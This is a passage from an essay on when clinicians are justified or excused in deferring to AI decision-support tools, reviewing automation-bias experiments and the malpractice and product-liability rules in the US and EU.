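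Weighing is also harder in ethics because there is no independent record of whether a system was right. Doctors can find out whether a patient had a heart attack and count how often the chest-pain system was right. An ethics program's 90 percent accuracy is only how often it agreed with the ethicists who labelled the cases. Staff who defer to it are deferring to those ethicists, who never heard of this boy and can't be asked for their reasons. An accuracy figure that could justify deferring on a diagnosis is therefore a much weaker reason to defer on whether to force drugs on him.

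### Whether justified deference is an excuse

A doctor who was justified in deferring did the right thing on the evidence she had, so she needs no excuse, though she still owes the patient an explanation. An excuse applies to someone who did the wrong thing but is not to blame, or only partly to blame. An error can also be understandable, as when a tired doctor follows advice she had good reason to question. That may persuade a panel to be lenient, but it isn't a defence.

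Kempt, Heilinger and Nagel (2022), in *I’m afraid I can’t let you do that, Doctor*, separate responsibility from blame in a similar way. They want the physician to keep the last word, including what they call a "prerogative to be wrong", though she must have reasons for rejecting a reasonable suggestion. They imagine two doctors who make the same wrong diagnosis, only one of whom had consulted a system. They find it plausible that the doctor who consulted it deserves less blame, because she had looked for another perspective. Both doctors remain responsible. Blaming her less is fair if the system confirmed what she already thought. She deserves less credit for consulting it if it contradicted her and she gave way without asking why.

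The junior doctor did defer to the system, and the illustrative figures suggest how the panel might judge her. Suppose she and the system were as accurate as the pair in the worked example, whether or not a patient was having a heart attack. If half of the patients who looked like this man were having heart attacks, his chance of having one was about 31 percent once she and the system disagreed. If only one in ten were, his chance was about 5 percent. In both cases the system was probably right and she was justified in believing it, but she was not justified in sending him home, because even a 5 percent chance of a heart attack is high enough to warrant another blood test.

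So she was justified in deferring to the system when forming a belief about his diagnosis, but not when deciding to discharge him, and she needs an excuse for the discharge. Her employer's assurance partly excuses her, since nobody had told her how much less she should rely on the system when she disagreed with it. Byrnes and Robinson argue that the more authority a hospital gives to a system's recommendations, the less its staff can do to stop a bad one, and that this should affect how much responsibility they bear. If the department had in practice required doctors to follow the score, most of the blame for the discharge would belong to whoever made that rule. But the guideline left her free to order the test, and her suspicion gave her a reason to order it.

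The doctor in Holm and colleagues' original case had no contrary opinion, and the treatment fitted the symptoms reasonably well. If the system had a good record with patients like hers and someone had shown her that record, she was justified in believing the system's recommendation and in acting on it. If she relied only on her employer's false assurance that the record was good, her deference was unjustified but fully excused, provided she had no reason to doubt the assurance. Her patient could still ask her to explain what happened and ask her employer why it had misled her.

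## How often clinicians follow wrong advice

It is easier to blame the junior doctor for setting aside her suspicion if most competent doctors would not have done so. Researchers can test this by giving clinicians deliberately wrong advice and counting how many follow it. They gave nurses wrong advice by telephone long before anyone ran such tests with software.

### Nurses and a voice on the telephone

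In 1966 the psychiatrist Charles Hofling and his colleagues reported an experiment on 22 nurses working evening shifts on hospital wards in the United States. A man none of them had met phoned each nurse, called himself Dr Smith, and asked her to give a patient 20 milligrams of a drug called Astroten. The label gave the maximum daily dose as 10 milligrams, and hospital rules did not allow nurses to act on such a call. Of the 22 nurses, 21 set out to give the dose. The pills were harmless, and an observer stopped each nurse before she reached the patient.

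When the researchers described the same situation to 33 other nurses, 31 said they would refuse, according to Simply Psychology's *Hofling Hospital Experiment (1966)*. People are evidently poor at predicting how they will respond to such an order, which is a reason for caution about interview studies, such as the one with intensive-care nurses in Istanbul.

Simply Psychology reports that about half of the nurses who complied had noticed the overdose but assumed that a doctor's dose must be safe, while others had never noticed it. Nurses later told interviewers that many doctors gave orders by telephone and became seriously annoyed if nurses didn't obey.

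Steven Rank and Cardell Jacobson repeated the experiment in 1977 with some changes. The drug was Valium, a sedative the nurses knew. The caller gave the name of a real doctor they knew, and the nurses could talk to each other before acting. Only 2 of 18 obeyed, according to *Hofling et al. (1966)*, a set of student revision cards from Get Revising.

The share of nurses who complied therefore fell from 95 percent to 11 percent. A nurse who knew the drug could see that the dose was too high, and a colleague could confirm it. Rank and Jacobson changed both conditions at once, and a decade had passed, so these figures don't show how much each difference contributed. But they are evidence against explaining Hofling's result by doctors' rank alone, because most of the nurses refused a doctor they knew, who should have been harder to refuse than a stranger.

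The junior doctor knew what a heart attack looks like, so she had the relevant knowledge, as Rank and Jacobson's nurses did. But like Hofling's nurses, she acted without asking anyone.

### Experiments with AI advice up to 2023

For *Do as AI say* (2021), Gaube, Suresh and colleagues showed chest X-rays to 138 radiologists and to 127 doctors in internal or emergency medicine, who often read such images but have less training in it. Each doctor saw eight cases online, each with a short history and a suggested diagnosis, and the diagnosis was wrong in two of them. Human experts wrote all the advice, but the researchers told some participants that it came from an AI system and others that it came from an experienced radiologist.

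Labeling the advice as coming from AI made no significant difference to the doctors' accuracy. Radiologists did 40 percent better with right advice than with wrong advice, and the other doctors did 38 percent better. Radiologists rated the advice lower when they thought it came from AI, but they relied on it just as much.

Gaube and colleagues call a doctor "susceptible" if she got every case with wrong advice wrong. This was true of 28 percent of the radiologists and 42 percent of the other doctors, while 28 percent of the radiologists and 17 percent of the others resisted all the wrong advice. Each doctor saw only two wrong suggestions, which is too few to show that some doctors are gullible and others critical. If every radiologist had had an even chance of getting each of those cases right, about a quarter would have gotten both wrong and about a quarter both right, close to the 28 percent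 observed for each.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues studied 27 radiologists who rated mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists believed that a new AI product was suggesting the ratings, but the researchers had prepared them. The first 10 suggestions were all right, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review, gives the share of mammograms that the readers rated correctly:

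| Readers | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Inexperienced** | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| **Moderately experienced** | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| **Very experienced** | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced readers got more than half of the wrongly advised cases wrong.

Both experiments compare wrong advice with right advice, so their figures combine two effects. Some doctors got a case wrong because the advice misled them, and others because the case was hard and they lacked the help that right advice would have given. To separate these effects, researchers need to know how the same clinicians perform without advice.

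In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) compared clinicians' accuracy when shown AI predictions with their baseline accuracy. They gave hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states nine written cases of acute respiratory failure and asked whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. According to The Hospitalist, 226 clinicians saw AI predictions with explanations and 231 saw predictions without explanations. Some predictions came from a model the researchers had deliberately biased, for example towards pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. A standard model with explanations raised accuracy by 4.4 percentage points over the baseline. The biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, and image-based explanations didn't prevent the drop.

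### Trials since 2025

An obvious response to these results is to train doctors to question AI advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all had such training. Their 20-hour course covered what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each doctor then had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, with the option of consulting recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the doctors received the recommendations unaltered, and the other half received a set in which the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six.

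Three reviewers, who did not know which group each doctor was in, scored the doctors' possible diagnoses, their evidence for and against each one, and the next tests they proposed. Doctors averaged 84.9 percent with sound recommendations and 73.3 percent with the flawed set, an adjusted difference of 14 points (95 percent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Their leading diagnosis was right in 90.5 percent of cases in the group given sound recommendations and 76.1 percent in the group given the flawed set.

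These averages probably understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because they include the three cases that the researchers did not alter. If the two groups did equally well on those, the gap on the altered cases was about 28 points. The averages also include doctors who never looked at the recommendations, since only about 70 percent of each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician. However, the comparison group again received good advice, so part of the gap comes from missing that help rather than from being misled.

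*Automation bias in action*, a July 2026 study by Taib, Partridge and colleagues, avoids that problem and uses a real commercial AI tool. It tracked the eyes of 10 readers from the NHS breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers examined mammograms from 60 cases unaided and again six weeks later with the tool, which had failed to flag a cancer in 14 of them. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the readers' median sensitivity for those cancers (the share they caught) was 71 percent unaided and 39 percent with the tool.

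False alarms had a different effect. On 14 healthy cases that the tool wrongly flagged, the share that readers correctly cleared (their specificity) rose from 21 percent without the tool to 39 percent with it. One normal mammogram carried three prompts, two with suspicion scores of 35 percent and one with 10 percent. Six of the ten readers marked something suspicious on it unaided, but only two did so with the tool. The readers may have found the low scores reassuring, in which case they still deferred to the tool, but to its scores instead of its flags. The tool may also have made them more reluctant to recall anyone, which would explain both results even if they didn't trust any particular output.

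*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports a simulated diagnostic study of 223 healthcare professionals. Correct AI support made an accurate decision ten times as likely (presumably an odds ratio), while incorrect support made the professionals significantly less accurate than they were without AI.

### Ignoring good advice

Clinicians also fail to use advice that would have helped them. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) compared doctors who had a language model with doctors who had only their usual resources. The study, summarised in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, gave fifty doctors an hour for up to six written cases. The median score was 76 percent with the model and 74 percent without it, a difference that could easily be chance. The model on its own scored 16 points higher than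 the doctors without it, so doctors who had it left most of its advantage unused.

A doctor who asks a language model one narrow question will get less from it than a researcher who gives it the whole case, so a doctor who gains little from the model hasn't necessarily rejected good advice. But some clinicians do reject good advice. Strong and colleagues found studies in which clinicians dismissed alerts or were reluctant to adopt a system. In other studies, clinicians' trust in a system fell sharply after they saw it make errors, even though it was still performing within the expected range.

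Medical Economics reports that roughly 75 percent of studies on the question find "algorithm aversion", a tendency to distrust and override algorithmic advice, and that it is strongest among highly trained experts. But *An interdisciplinary perspective on AI-supported decision making in medicine*, by Ammeling, Aubreville and colleagues, describes the evidence as mixed, with some researchers finding that people prefer advice from algorithms. People also tend to give too little weight to advice from other humans, so a doctor who ignores software may just be treating its advice as she would a colleague's. In a study by Gaube and colleagues, radiologists expressed an aversion to AI but did not act on it.

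Both kinds of error matter when a hospital decides whether to use a system. As a rough illustration, suppose a standard model always produced the 4.4-point gain that Jabbour and colleagues reported, and a biased one always produced the 11.3-point loss. Clinicians would gain overall as long as they used the biased model in fewer than about 28 percent of cases. A system can therefore improve a department's overall results while regularly misleading its doctors. Similarly, a warning that made doctors distrust every output would reduce wrong deference but could still leave patients worse off.

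### Test cases and real patients

Of these experiments, only the two with nurses took place on working wards, and even there the order was staged. Gaube and colleagues used a website, Dratsch and colleagues used a simulated product, and the trial in Pakistan used written cases. Taib and colleagues used real mammograms and a commercial tool, but no patient was waiting for the result. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomised evidence comes from static written cases or structured tasks. In that study, doctors could use a voice-based system during consultations, but these were also simulated.

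Wrong advice is also far more common in these tests than a hospital would accept. It made up a quarter of the cases in Gaube and colleagues' study, 30 percent of the last 40 in Dratsch and colleagues', and half of the altered set in the Pakistani trial. Doctors who see that many errors may become suspicious, but they may stop looking for mistakes after seeing a system get a hundred cases right. Two-thirds of the cases in Taib and colleagues' study had cancer, whereas very few do in normal screening.

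Hospital doctors may follow wrong advice less often than participants in an experiment, because they have more at stake and can re-examine the patient or phone somebody. But they are also busier and more tired, and the registry entry for the Pakistani trial on MedPath lists time pressure, fatigue and financial incentives for speed among the factors that could worsen automation bias in practice. Nobody knows which of these differences have the larger effect.

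Studies of AI in actual use rarely measure how often clinicians follow wrong advice either. Only 11 of the 140 studies that Strong and colleagues reviewed were designed to examine implementation, and few of the 140 measured the effects on patients. Prospective studies of breast screening have reported that radiologists find more cancers with AI support. This is a net effect, so radiologists may still have missed some cancers because the software missed them. To count those, a hospital would have to record what the radiologist thought before seeing the output, what the output was, and whether the patient turned out to have cancer.

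### Obedience, inattention and trust

A clinician may follow wrong advice out of obedience, because they didn't check it, or because they checked it and reasonably judged that the source was more likely to be right. In most experiments, the clinician's answer alone doesn't show which of these happened. Hofling's nurses showed signs of all three. Some feared an angry doctor, some didn't notice the dose, and some noticed it but trusted the doctor to know better.

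Obedience probably explains little of what happened in the AI experiments. Nobody could discipline a radiologist for disagreeing with a suggestion on a website, and telling participants that the advice came from an experienced colleague made it no more persuasive. The junior doctor's managers did pressure her, and if such pressure matters, the experiments may underestimate how often doctors follow wrong advice at work.

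The evidence on inattention is mixed. AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo* reports that a team at Radboud University Medical Center found that radiologists with AI support spent more time on the areas it flagged and less on the rest of the breast. That would help when the flags are right but make a cancer elsewhere easier to miss. Gaube and colleagues likewise found that wrong advice had large effects when the abnormality was behind the heart or at the top of the lung, where doctors are known to miss things.

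Taib and colleagues measured only small changes in gaze. On cancers that the tool had missed, readers' eyes settled 0.44 times a second instead of 0.47, and for 0.54 seconds at a time instead of 0.56. Those are drops of about 6 and 4 percent, while sensitivity fell by nearly half. Unless the averages hide some readers who never looked at the tumour, many readers must have looked at the right place and decided that it was nothing.

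In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) also found that doctors who look harder do not necessarily resist wrong advice. They put 19 intensive-care doctors in a simulated ward with a mannequin and an experimenter playing the nurse. Each doctor chose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure, saw a safe or unsafe AI recommendation, and then confirmed or changed the doses. The researchers measured the advice's influence by dividing the doctor's change in dose by the gap between the original dose and the recommended one. A doctor who planned 100 millilitres an hour, saw a recommendation of 300 and settled on 150 would score 0.25.

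The doctors' eyes settled on the AI screen more often when the recommendation was unsafe, an average of 962 times against 704, so they probably noticed that something was odd. But how much they looked at the screen was not clearly related to how far they moved towards the advice. With 19 doctors, the study could have missed a modest relation.

The evidence for trust is better. Dratsch and colleagues gave their readers ten good suggestions before the bad ones. Readers who then relied on the system had some reason to, even though the researchers had arranged its record to mislead them. Ammeling and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 129 datasets in which only information about the adviser's quality independently predicted how much weight people gave to advice. People whose trust is reasonable should respond to that kind of information, but they can still overestimate the adviser.

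Trust doesn't fully explain why doctors follow wrong advice, though. Gaube and colleagues report that doctors often relied on wrong advice but felt less confident about it. At least some of them doubted the advice and followed it anyway, as the junior doctor did.

An experiment could separate the causes by varying one condition at a time. If doctors are trusting reasonably, they should follow a system less often when told it is right 60 percent of the time than when told 95 percent. If they are obeying, it should matter more whether a manager will ask why they disagreed. If they are not looking, putting the contradictory finding at the top of the screen should make them follow wrong advice less often. The researchers could also ask participants afterwards, as Hofling's team did, whether they had noticed the finding.

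### What reduces wrong deference

Kempt and Nagel's rule of disagreement requires a doctor to make her own diagnosis before she sees the system's. Research described in Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* gives this order some support. Both laypeople and doctors deferred more when they saw the AI's recommendation first, and doctors deferred most strongly when a language model's explanation came first.

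Whether radiologists saw the AI's answer before or after judging the image made very little difference in an experiment by Pesapane and colleagues. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports that when the AI was wrong, radiologists followed it in 65 of 180 cases (36.1 percent) if they saw its answer first, and revised their judgement in the wrong direction in 61 of 180 (33.9 percent) if they judged the image first.

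So a doctor who makes her own decision first may still change her mind. But Kempt and Nagel's rule doesn't depend on her keeping to that decision, because it would have sent each of those 61 cases to a colleague before she could act on the new one.

It is hard to say how much a colleague helps. The fall from 21 of 22 nurses to 2 of 18 is the largest difference in any of these experiments, but Rank and Jacobson's nurses also knew the drug. Ammeling and colleagues cite a study in which people received advice from three peers, and one peer who agreed with their initial judgement clearly reduced the influence of those who disagreed. A colleague who shared the junior doctor's suspicion might have given her the confidence to order a second blood test, but could equally have helped her ignore the system on a day when it was right.

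*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial of warnings about uncertainty with 72 AI-trained doctors. The doctors worked through six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmark tests and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a coloured traffic light. This group scored 7.6 points higher than doctors who saw only the recommendations (95 percent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Because half of the recommendations were sound, the score also reflects any good advice that the warnings led doctors to reject.

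The researchers averaged ratings from three language models of different families instead of using ChatGPT's own confidence, so the traffic light was closer to a second opinion. There was no particular reason to expect those models to share an error that a researcher had inserted by hand. But if a model's mistake comes from something common to most medical training data, the others might make it too, and the light might be green.

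Explanations have a less consistent record. In Pesapane and colleagues' experiment, heat maps showing which part of the image had influenced the AI cut wrong deference roughly in half, from 36.1 to 17.8 percent when the AI's answer came first and from 33.9 to 17.2 percent when it came second. Jabbour and colleagues found no such protection. In Nagendran and colleagues' study, doctors did not clearly pay more attention to explanations when the advice was unsafe, and how much they looked at an explanation was unrelated to how useful they said it was. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which AI predictions raised the accuracy of 35 neurosurgeons from 82.5 to 87.7 percent. Adding explanations raised it to 88.5 percent, which was not a significant further gain.

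The difference may arise because a heat map helps only clinicians who can tell that the AI relied on the wrong part of the image. Radiologists often can, but a hospital doctor who relies on them to read her X-rays may find a coloured patch over the lung convincing. Nobody seems to have tested this directly, and the clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' study differed from those in Pesapane's in other ways.

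Some of the simpler remedies look weak. Doctors in the Pakistani trial followed wrong advice despite twenty hours of training. Gaube and colleagues suggested that doctors might rely on AI less if they received its advice only on request, but consulting ChatGPT was already voluntary in the Pakistani trial. Thomas Dratsch told RSNA, the radiologists' society, that users who feel accountable for their own decisions are less prone to automation bias. Salloch and Eriksen were less hopeful that accountability would help.

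A hospital or manufacturer can also change which errors reach the doctor. Taib and colleagues recommend setting mammography tools to miss fewer cancers, because readers may dismiss false alarms but tend to overlook cancers the tool doesn't mark. They warn against adding many prompts, since readers took a median of 34 seconds on cases with four or more prompts and 25 seconds on cases with none. The chest-pain system could similarly use a lower risk threshold for recommending discharge, but this would mean more blood tests for people who turn out to be well.

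### Why the cause matters to the excuse

A clinician's defence for an error depends partly on why she made it. If she trusted the advice, and was justified both in believing it and in acting on it, she needs no excuse. If she was obeying someone, her excuse depends on what she risked by refusing and how clearly she saw the danger. A nurse who noticed an overdose but gave it because she feared an angry scene with the doctor has a poor excuse, though some of the blame belongs to doctors who made such scenes.

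How much "I didn't notice" excuses a clinician depends on why they didn't notice. Reading a drug label takes a few seconds and is part of a nurse's job. Finding a faint tumour that the software has left unmarked is much harder, so a radiologist who misses one after looking almost as carefully as usual has made something closer to an ordinary human error.

The rates also matter because a panel can't assume that any competent reader would have caught an error when very experienced readers get more than half of the wrongly advised cases wrong. A common failing can still be blameworthy, and exceeding the dose on a label was unacceptable even though 21 of 22 nurses were prepared to do it. But a hospital can plan for a failing it knows is common. If it relies on its doctors to catch the system's mistakes when experiments show that they often don't, it has to answer for that reliance.

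The junior doctor suspected a heart attack before she read the score, so she did not overlook the danger. The panel therefore needs to find out whether she trusted the system or gave in to the people who wanted her to use it. It could ask whether she would have sent the patient home on the same score if the software had been on trial and nobody had minded whether she followed it. If so, her defence depends on what she knew about the system's record. If she would have ordered the second blood test instead, the panel should also question whoever made her feel she couldn't.

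## Where blame and legal liability fall

The hospital's panel can ask the junior doctor why she followed the score, but it cannot make anyone pay for the patient's care. The patient has to sue or settle to get that money, and his chances depend partly on how jurors or medical experts would judge the doctor's decision. Few such cases have reached a court, so researchers have tested people's reactions with hypothetical ones.

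### Whether following the advice protects the doctor

In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked American adults to judge a physician treating a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI system recommends either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug (900 milligrams every three weeks) or a nonstandard one (4,500 milligrams), and the physician either follows the recommendation or gives the other dose. Each participant read one of the four versions, and in all of them the treatment harms the patient. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision. A higher rating suggests a lower risk of liability.

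Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment with new samples. They included German physicians because German courts appoint independent medical experts, whose opinions often decide whether care was acceptable. The mean ratings were:

| What the physician did | US public, 2020 | US public, 2023 | German public | German physicians |
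|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Followed the AI, standard dose** | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| **Followed the AI, nonstandard dose** | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| **Overruled the AI, standard dose** | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| **Overruled the AI, nonstandard dose** | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

In 2020, following the AI raised the rating by 1.22 points at either dose, while giving the standard dose raised it by 0.68. Legal scholars had expected the reverse, because malpractice law favours standard care. In 2023 the two effects were 0.42 and 0.29. The four American ratings fell in the same order as before, and Tacconelli and colleagues call this a replication, but the effect of following the AI was only about a third of its 2020 size. The two studies worded the question differently, which may account for some of the drop.

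The German public gave more weight to the standard dose than to the AI's advice. German physicians were more lenient than either public, and rated a colleague who followed the AI at about 6, whichever dose she gave. But only 248 physicians took part, all from four university hospitals, and few of them may have had as much experience as a court's expert.

Every version of the story in these experiments ends in harm, so the ratings measure how people judge a doctor once something has gone wrong. They don't show that the junior doctor was safer sending her patient home. As Tobia and colleagues point out, her risk also depends on how likely the harm was to begin with. If she had ordered a second blood test against the system's advice, the patient would probably have had much less to sue over.

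The problem is worse for radiologists because the software's finding stays on record. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment, published in NEJM AI, in which more than 1,300 people judged a radiologist who had missed an abnormality. In the version about a brain bleed, about 56 percent sided with the patient when the radiologist had used no AI. That share was 50 percent when an AI system had also missed the bleed, a difference that could be due to chance, and about 73 percent when the system had found it. Michael Bernstein, the lead author, said that missing something AI correctly finds could be worse for a radiologist than missing it without AI.

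According to AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*, participants who had learned the AI system's error rates judged the radiologist less harshly for disagreeing with it. This makes sense, since a radiologist who dismisses a flag looks careless unless the jury knows how many flags are false.

In a follow-up study, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* tested whether the way a radiologist works with AI affects how people judge a missed diagnosis. The 282 participants read about a 50-year-old patient whose radiologist had missed a bleed that the AI flagged. Nearly 75 percent thought he had failed in his duty of care if he looked at the scan only once, after the AI had flagged it, compared with 53 percent if he had read it first on his own and then again with the AI's result. He reached the same wrong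 conclusion in both cases. Penn State's *How AI-integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* notes that the study did not explore the reasons for the difference. Participants may have taken the second look as a sign of care.

Kempt and Nagel's rule, which has doctors commit to a diagnosis before they see the system's, might therefore help in court as well as in the clinic, though it would not help every doctor. If the junior doctor had written down "suspected heart attack" before she saw the score, her note would prove that she had thought for herself, but also that she had reached the right diagnosis and then abandoned it.

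Hospitals may be more exposed to blame and legal action than doctors are. In two studies published in npj Digital Public Health and summarised by the University of Cambridge, Jungmin Choi, Yeun Joon Kim and colleagues found that people were more likely to hold a hospital responsible, complain and consider legal action when AI was involved in the harm than when only a human physician was involved. The reaction was weaker when the physician seemed to work actively with the AI rather than just rely on it. This is consistent with the American results, because the same jury could excuse a doctor for following the software and blame the hospital that provided it.

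*Perceived responsibility in AI-supported medicine* (Krügel, Ammeling and colleagues, 2024), a German study of 1,653 people, found that respondents tended to assign some of the moral responsibility for a diagnosis to the AI, and correspondingly less to the people working with it. This is some evidence for Bryson's fear that treating machines as agents shifts blame away from humans. However, *Public vs physician views of liability for artificial intelligence in health care* (2021) found that 66 percent of the American public and 57 percent of physicians would hold the physician responsible for an error in care delivered with AI. In the same survey, 44 percent of physicians would hold the vendor responsible, compared with 33 percent of the public.

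On this evidence, when a patient is harmed, a doctor who followed the system is better protected than one who overruled it, but has little or no more protection than one who had no system. The participants did not hear rival experts or deliberate with other jurors, and most malpractice claims settle before trial. But lawyers negotiate settlements based partly on what they expect a jury would decide, so these attitudes can matter even in cases that never reach a jury.

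### The chest-pain case under American law

To win a negligence claim in the United States, a patient must show that the doctor owed him a duty of care, that she breached it, and that the breach caused his injury. The duty is obvious. Whether she breached it depends on the standard of care, which *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery* (Hashimoto, Marwaha and colleagues, 2026) defines as the skill and care of a reasonably competent practitioner in the same specialty under similar circumstances.

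The patient's lawyers would call an emergency physician to testify that competent doctors order a second blood test when they suspect a heart attack. The junior doctor's lawyers would find another to testify that competent doctors rely on a system that outperforms cardiologists, especially if their department tells them to use it. Hashimoto and colleagues write that courts have been reluctant to let physicians blame a tool, and have held doctors liable for relying on erroneous guidelines or diagnostic software. They consider a surgeon negligent if she follows a recommendation that a reasonably prudent surgeon would have recognised as wrong. The junior doctor had some suspicion that the recommendation was wrong, which makes her easier to sue than a colleague who suspected nothing.

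The standard of care could also shift against doctors who ignore such systems. *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare* describes an emerging argument that physicians could be negligent for not using a highly accurate tool that would have prevented an error. A doctor might then face a claim whether she followed the software or not. Doctors already face a similar risk with tests, since they can be sued for misreading one or for not ordering it. Liability would be unfair only if the doctor could not have known which course was right.

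The patient would next have difficulty proving causation. His heart attack had already begun when he arrived, so the doctor would be liable only for the extra damage caused by the delay. Cardiologists would have to estimate how much heart muscle he would have kept if he had been treated promptly.

He could also sue the hospital, which usually has to pay for its employees' negligence and may have been negligent itself. Hashimoto and colleagues say that hospitals must vet a system, check that it suits their patients, monitor it and withdraw it if it performs badly. At trial, the hospital would have to produce whatever evidence it had for telling staff that the system was better than a cardiologist.

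The patient could argue that the manufacturer's design was defective or its warnings inadequate. The second argument is harder to make because of the learned intermediary doctrine, under which the maker of a drug or device can usually meet its duty to warn by warning the clinician. If the manufacturer had told doctors which heart attacks the system tended to miss, the patient could hardly complain that it hadn't told him. If it had told only the hospital's managers, his lawyers could argue that the warning never reached the person who needed it. Hashimoto and colleagues point out that manufacturers may also use their contracts to pass liability to the hospital.

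Terranova, Cestonaro and colleagues (2024), in *AI and professional liability assessment in healthcare*, match types of error to the parties who might be liable. For an incorrect AI recommendation, they name the people who trained or programmed the system, and perhaps the organisation that bought it. If a clinician uses the system badly or accepts its output passively, they name the physician, the facility or both. The discharge involves both types of error. The scheme shows whom the patient might sue but not how a court should divide the damages.

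The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, affects the claim indirectly. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, some decision-support software is not a medical device, so its maker needs no authorisation to sell it. To qualify for this exemption, the software must not analyse medical images or signals such as ECG traces. It must also let clinicians independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they need not rely mainly on the software. In January 2026, the FDA loosened its guidance on the exemption, including for some software that gives a single recommendation because only one is clinically appropriate.

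The chest-pain system wouldn't qualify, because the junior doctor couldn't see how it reached its conclusion. But the exemption gives companies a reason to present their products as reviewable, and that description could count against a doctor who didn't review the output. FDA authorisation doesn't usually protect the manufacturer from state-law claims about a device's safety. The Supreme Court has held that the agency's most demanding form of approval blocks most of these claims, but most AI devices reach the market by an easier route that generally leaves them open.

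No court seems to have settled how these rules apply to a clinician who followed a modern AI system's advice. Hashimoto and colleagues call precedent scarce, and Tacconelli and colleagues cite the shortage of real negligence cases as a reason for using invented ones. The best-known lawsuit over medical AI is against an insurer. *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm* (Killoran and Park, 2026) describes a class action that families of deceased patients brought against UnitedHealth in 2023. The families allege that an algorithm called nH Predict denied care that physicians had approved, and that the company knew 90 percent of its denials were wrong but counted on fewer than 1 percent of patients appealing. UnitedHealth denies wrongdoing and says the tool was only a clinical guide and never made coverage decisions.

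The case was still in progress in 2026. It will not decide when a doctor may defer to software, because the doctors involved disagreed with the outcome. But UnitedHealth's defence is that the software only advised and somebody else decided, and the makers of the chest-pain system would probably argue the same. If a court looked at how staff used nH Predict rather than how the company described it, patients' lawyers elsewhere would notice.

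### The same case in the European Union

The EU's AI Act is a safety law that regulates systems before they cause harm and doesn't compensate anyone afterwards. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems, which include many medical devices, so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers should be able to understand a system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard or override the output. Hospitals must assign oversight to staff with the necessary competence, training and authority.

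Giorgetti, Giorgetti and Boscolo-Berto (2025), in *Establishing new boundaries for medical liability*, explain that if the law makes a physician the supervisor of a system, a court hearing a negligence claim may be more inclined to treat the system's errors as failures of supervision. They imagine a clinic that reduces its physicians to checking the software's results and gives each of them more patients. With no time to check properly, the physician becomes what they call a "liability sponge", much like Lawton and colleagues' liability sink.

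The oversight duty could also help her, though. If the hospital gave her no training on the system's weaknesses and no time to question it, she could argue that the hospital had failed to provide the oversight the Act requires. However, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety certification, such as medical devices. Until then, the junior doctor's lawyers could cite Article 14 as good practice but not as a duty that the hospital had breached.

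The revised Product Liability Directive arrives sooner. It covers products that go on the market after 9 December 2026, while the 1985 directive continues to cover older ones. A patient who claims under it need not prove that anybody was careless. He has to show that the product was defective, that he suffered damage, and that the defect caused the damage. The new directive makes this easier in three ways:

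- It expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Under British law, as Holm and colleagues note, it is still contested whether software alone counts.
- A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence once the patient has presented a plausible case. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- If technical complexity makes the defect or its effect excessively hard to prove, the court can presume either one, provided the patient shows that it is likely.

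The patient would therefore not have to explain why the system gave him a low score, but he would still have to show that the system was probably less safe than people are entitled to expect. A single wrong score doesn't show that. Holm and colleagues imagine two systems that each identify 97 percent of patients with a certain cancer. Because the systems use different mathematical models, they may miss different patients, so one system's success with a patient the other missed doesn't show that the other is defective. If the chest-pain system missed heart attacks at random and no more often than its competitors, the claim would probably fail. If it regularly missed them in women or in patients with diabetes, a claim by a patient in the affected group would be much stronger.

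The manufacturer can also defend itself by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states can restrict this defence. Under the directive, courts can also presume a defect when a product breaches mandatory safety requirements. The postponement of the AI Act weakens this presumption because the Act's requirements for high-risk systems do not yet count, although the rules on medical devices still do.

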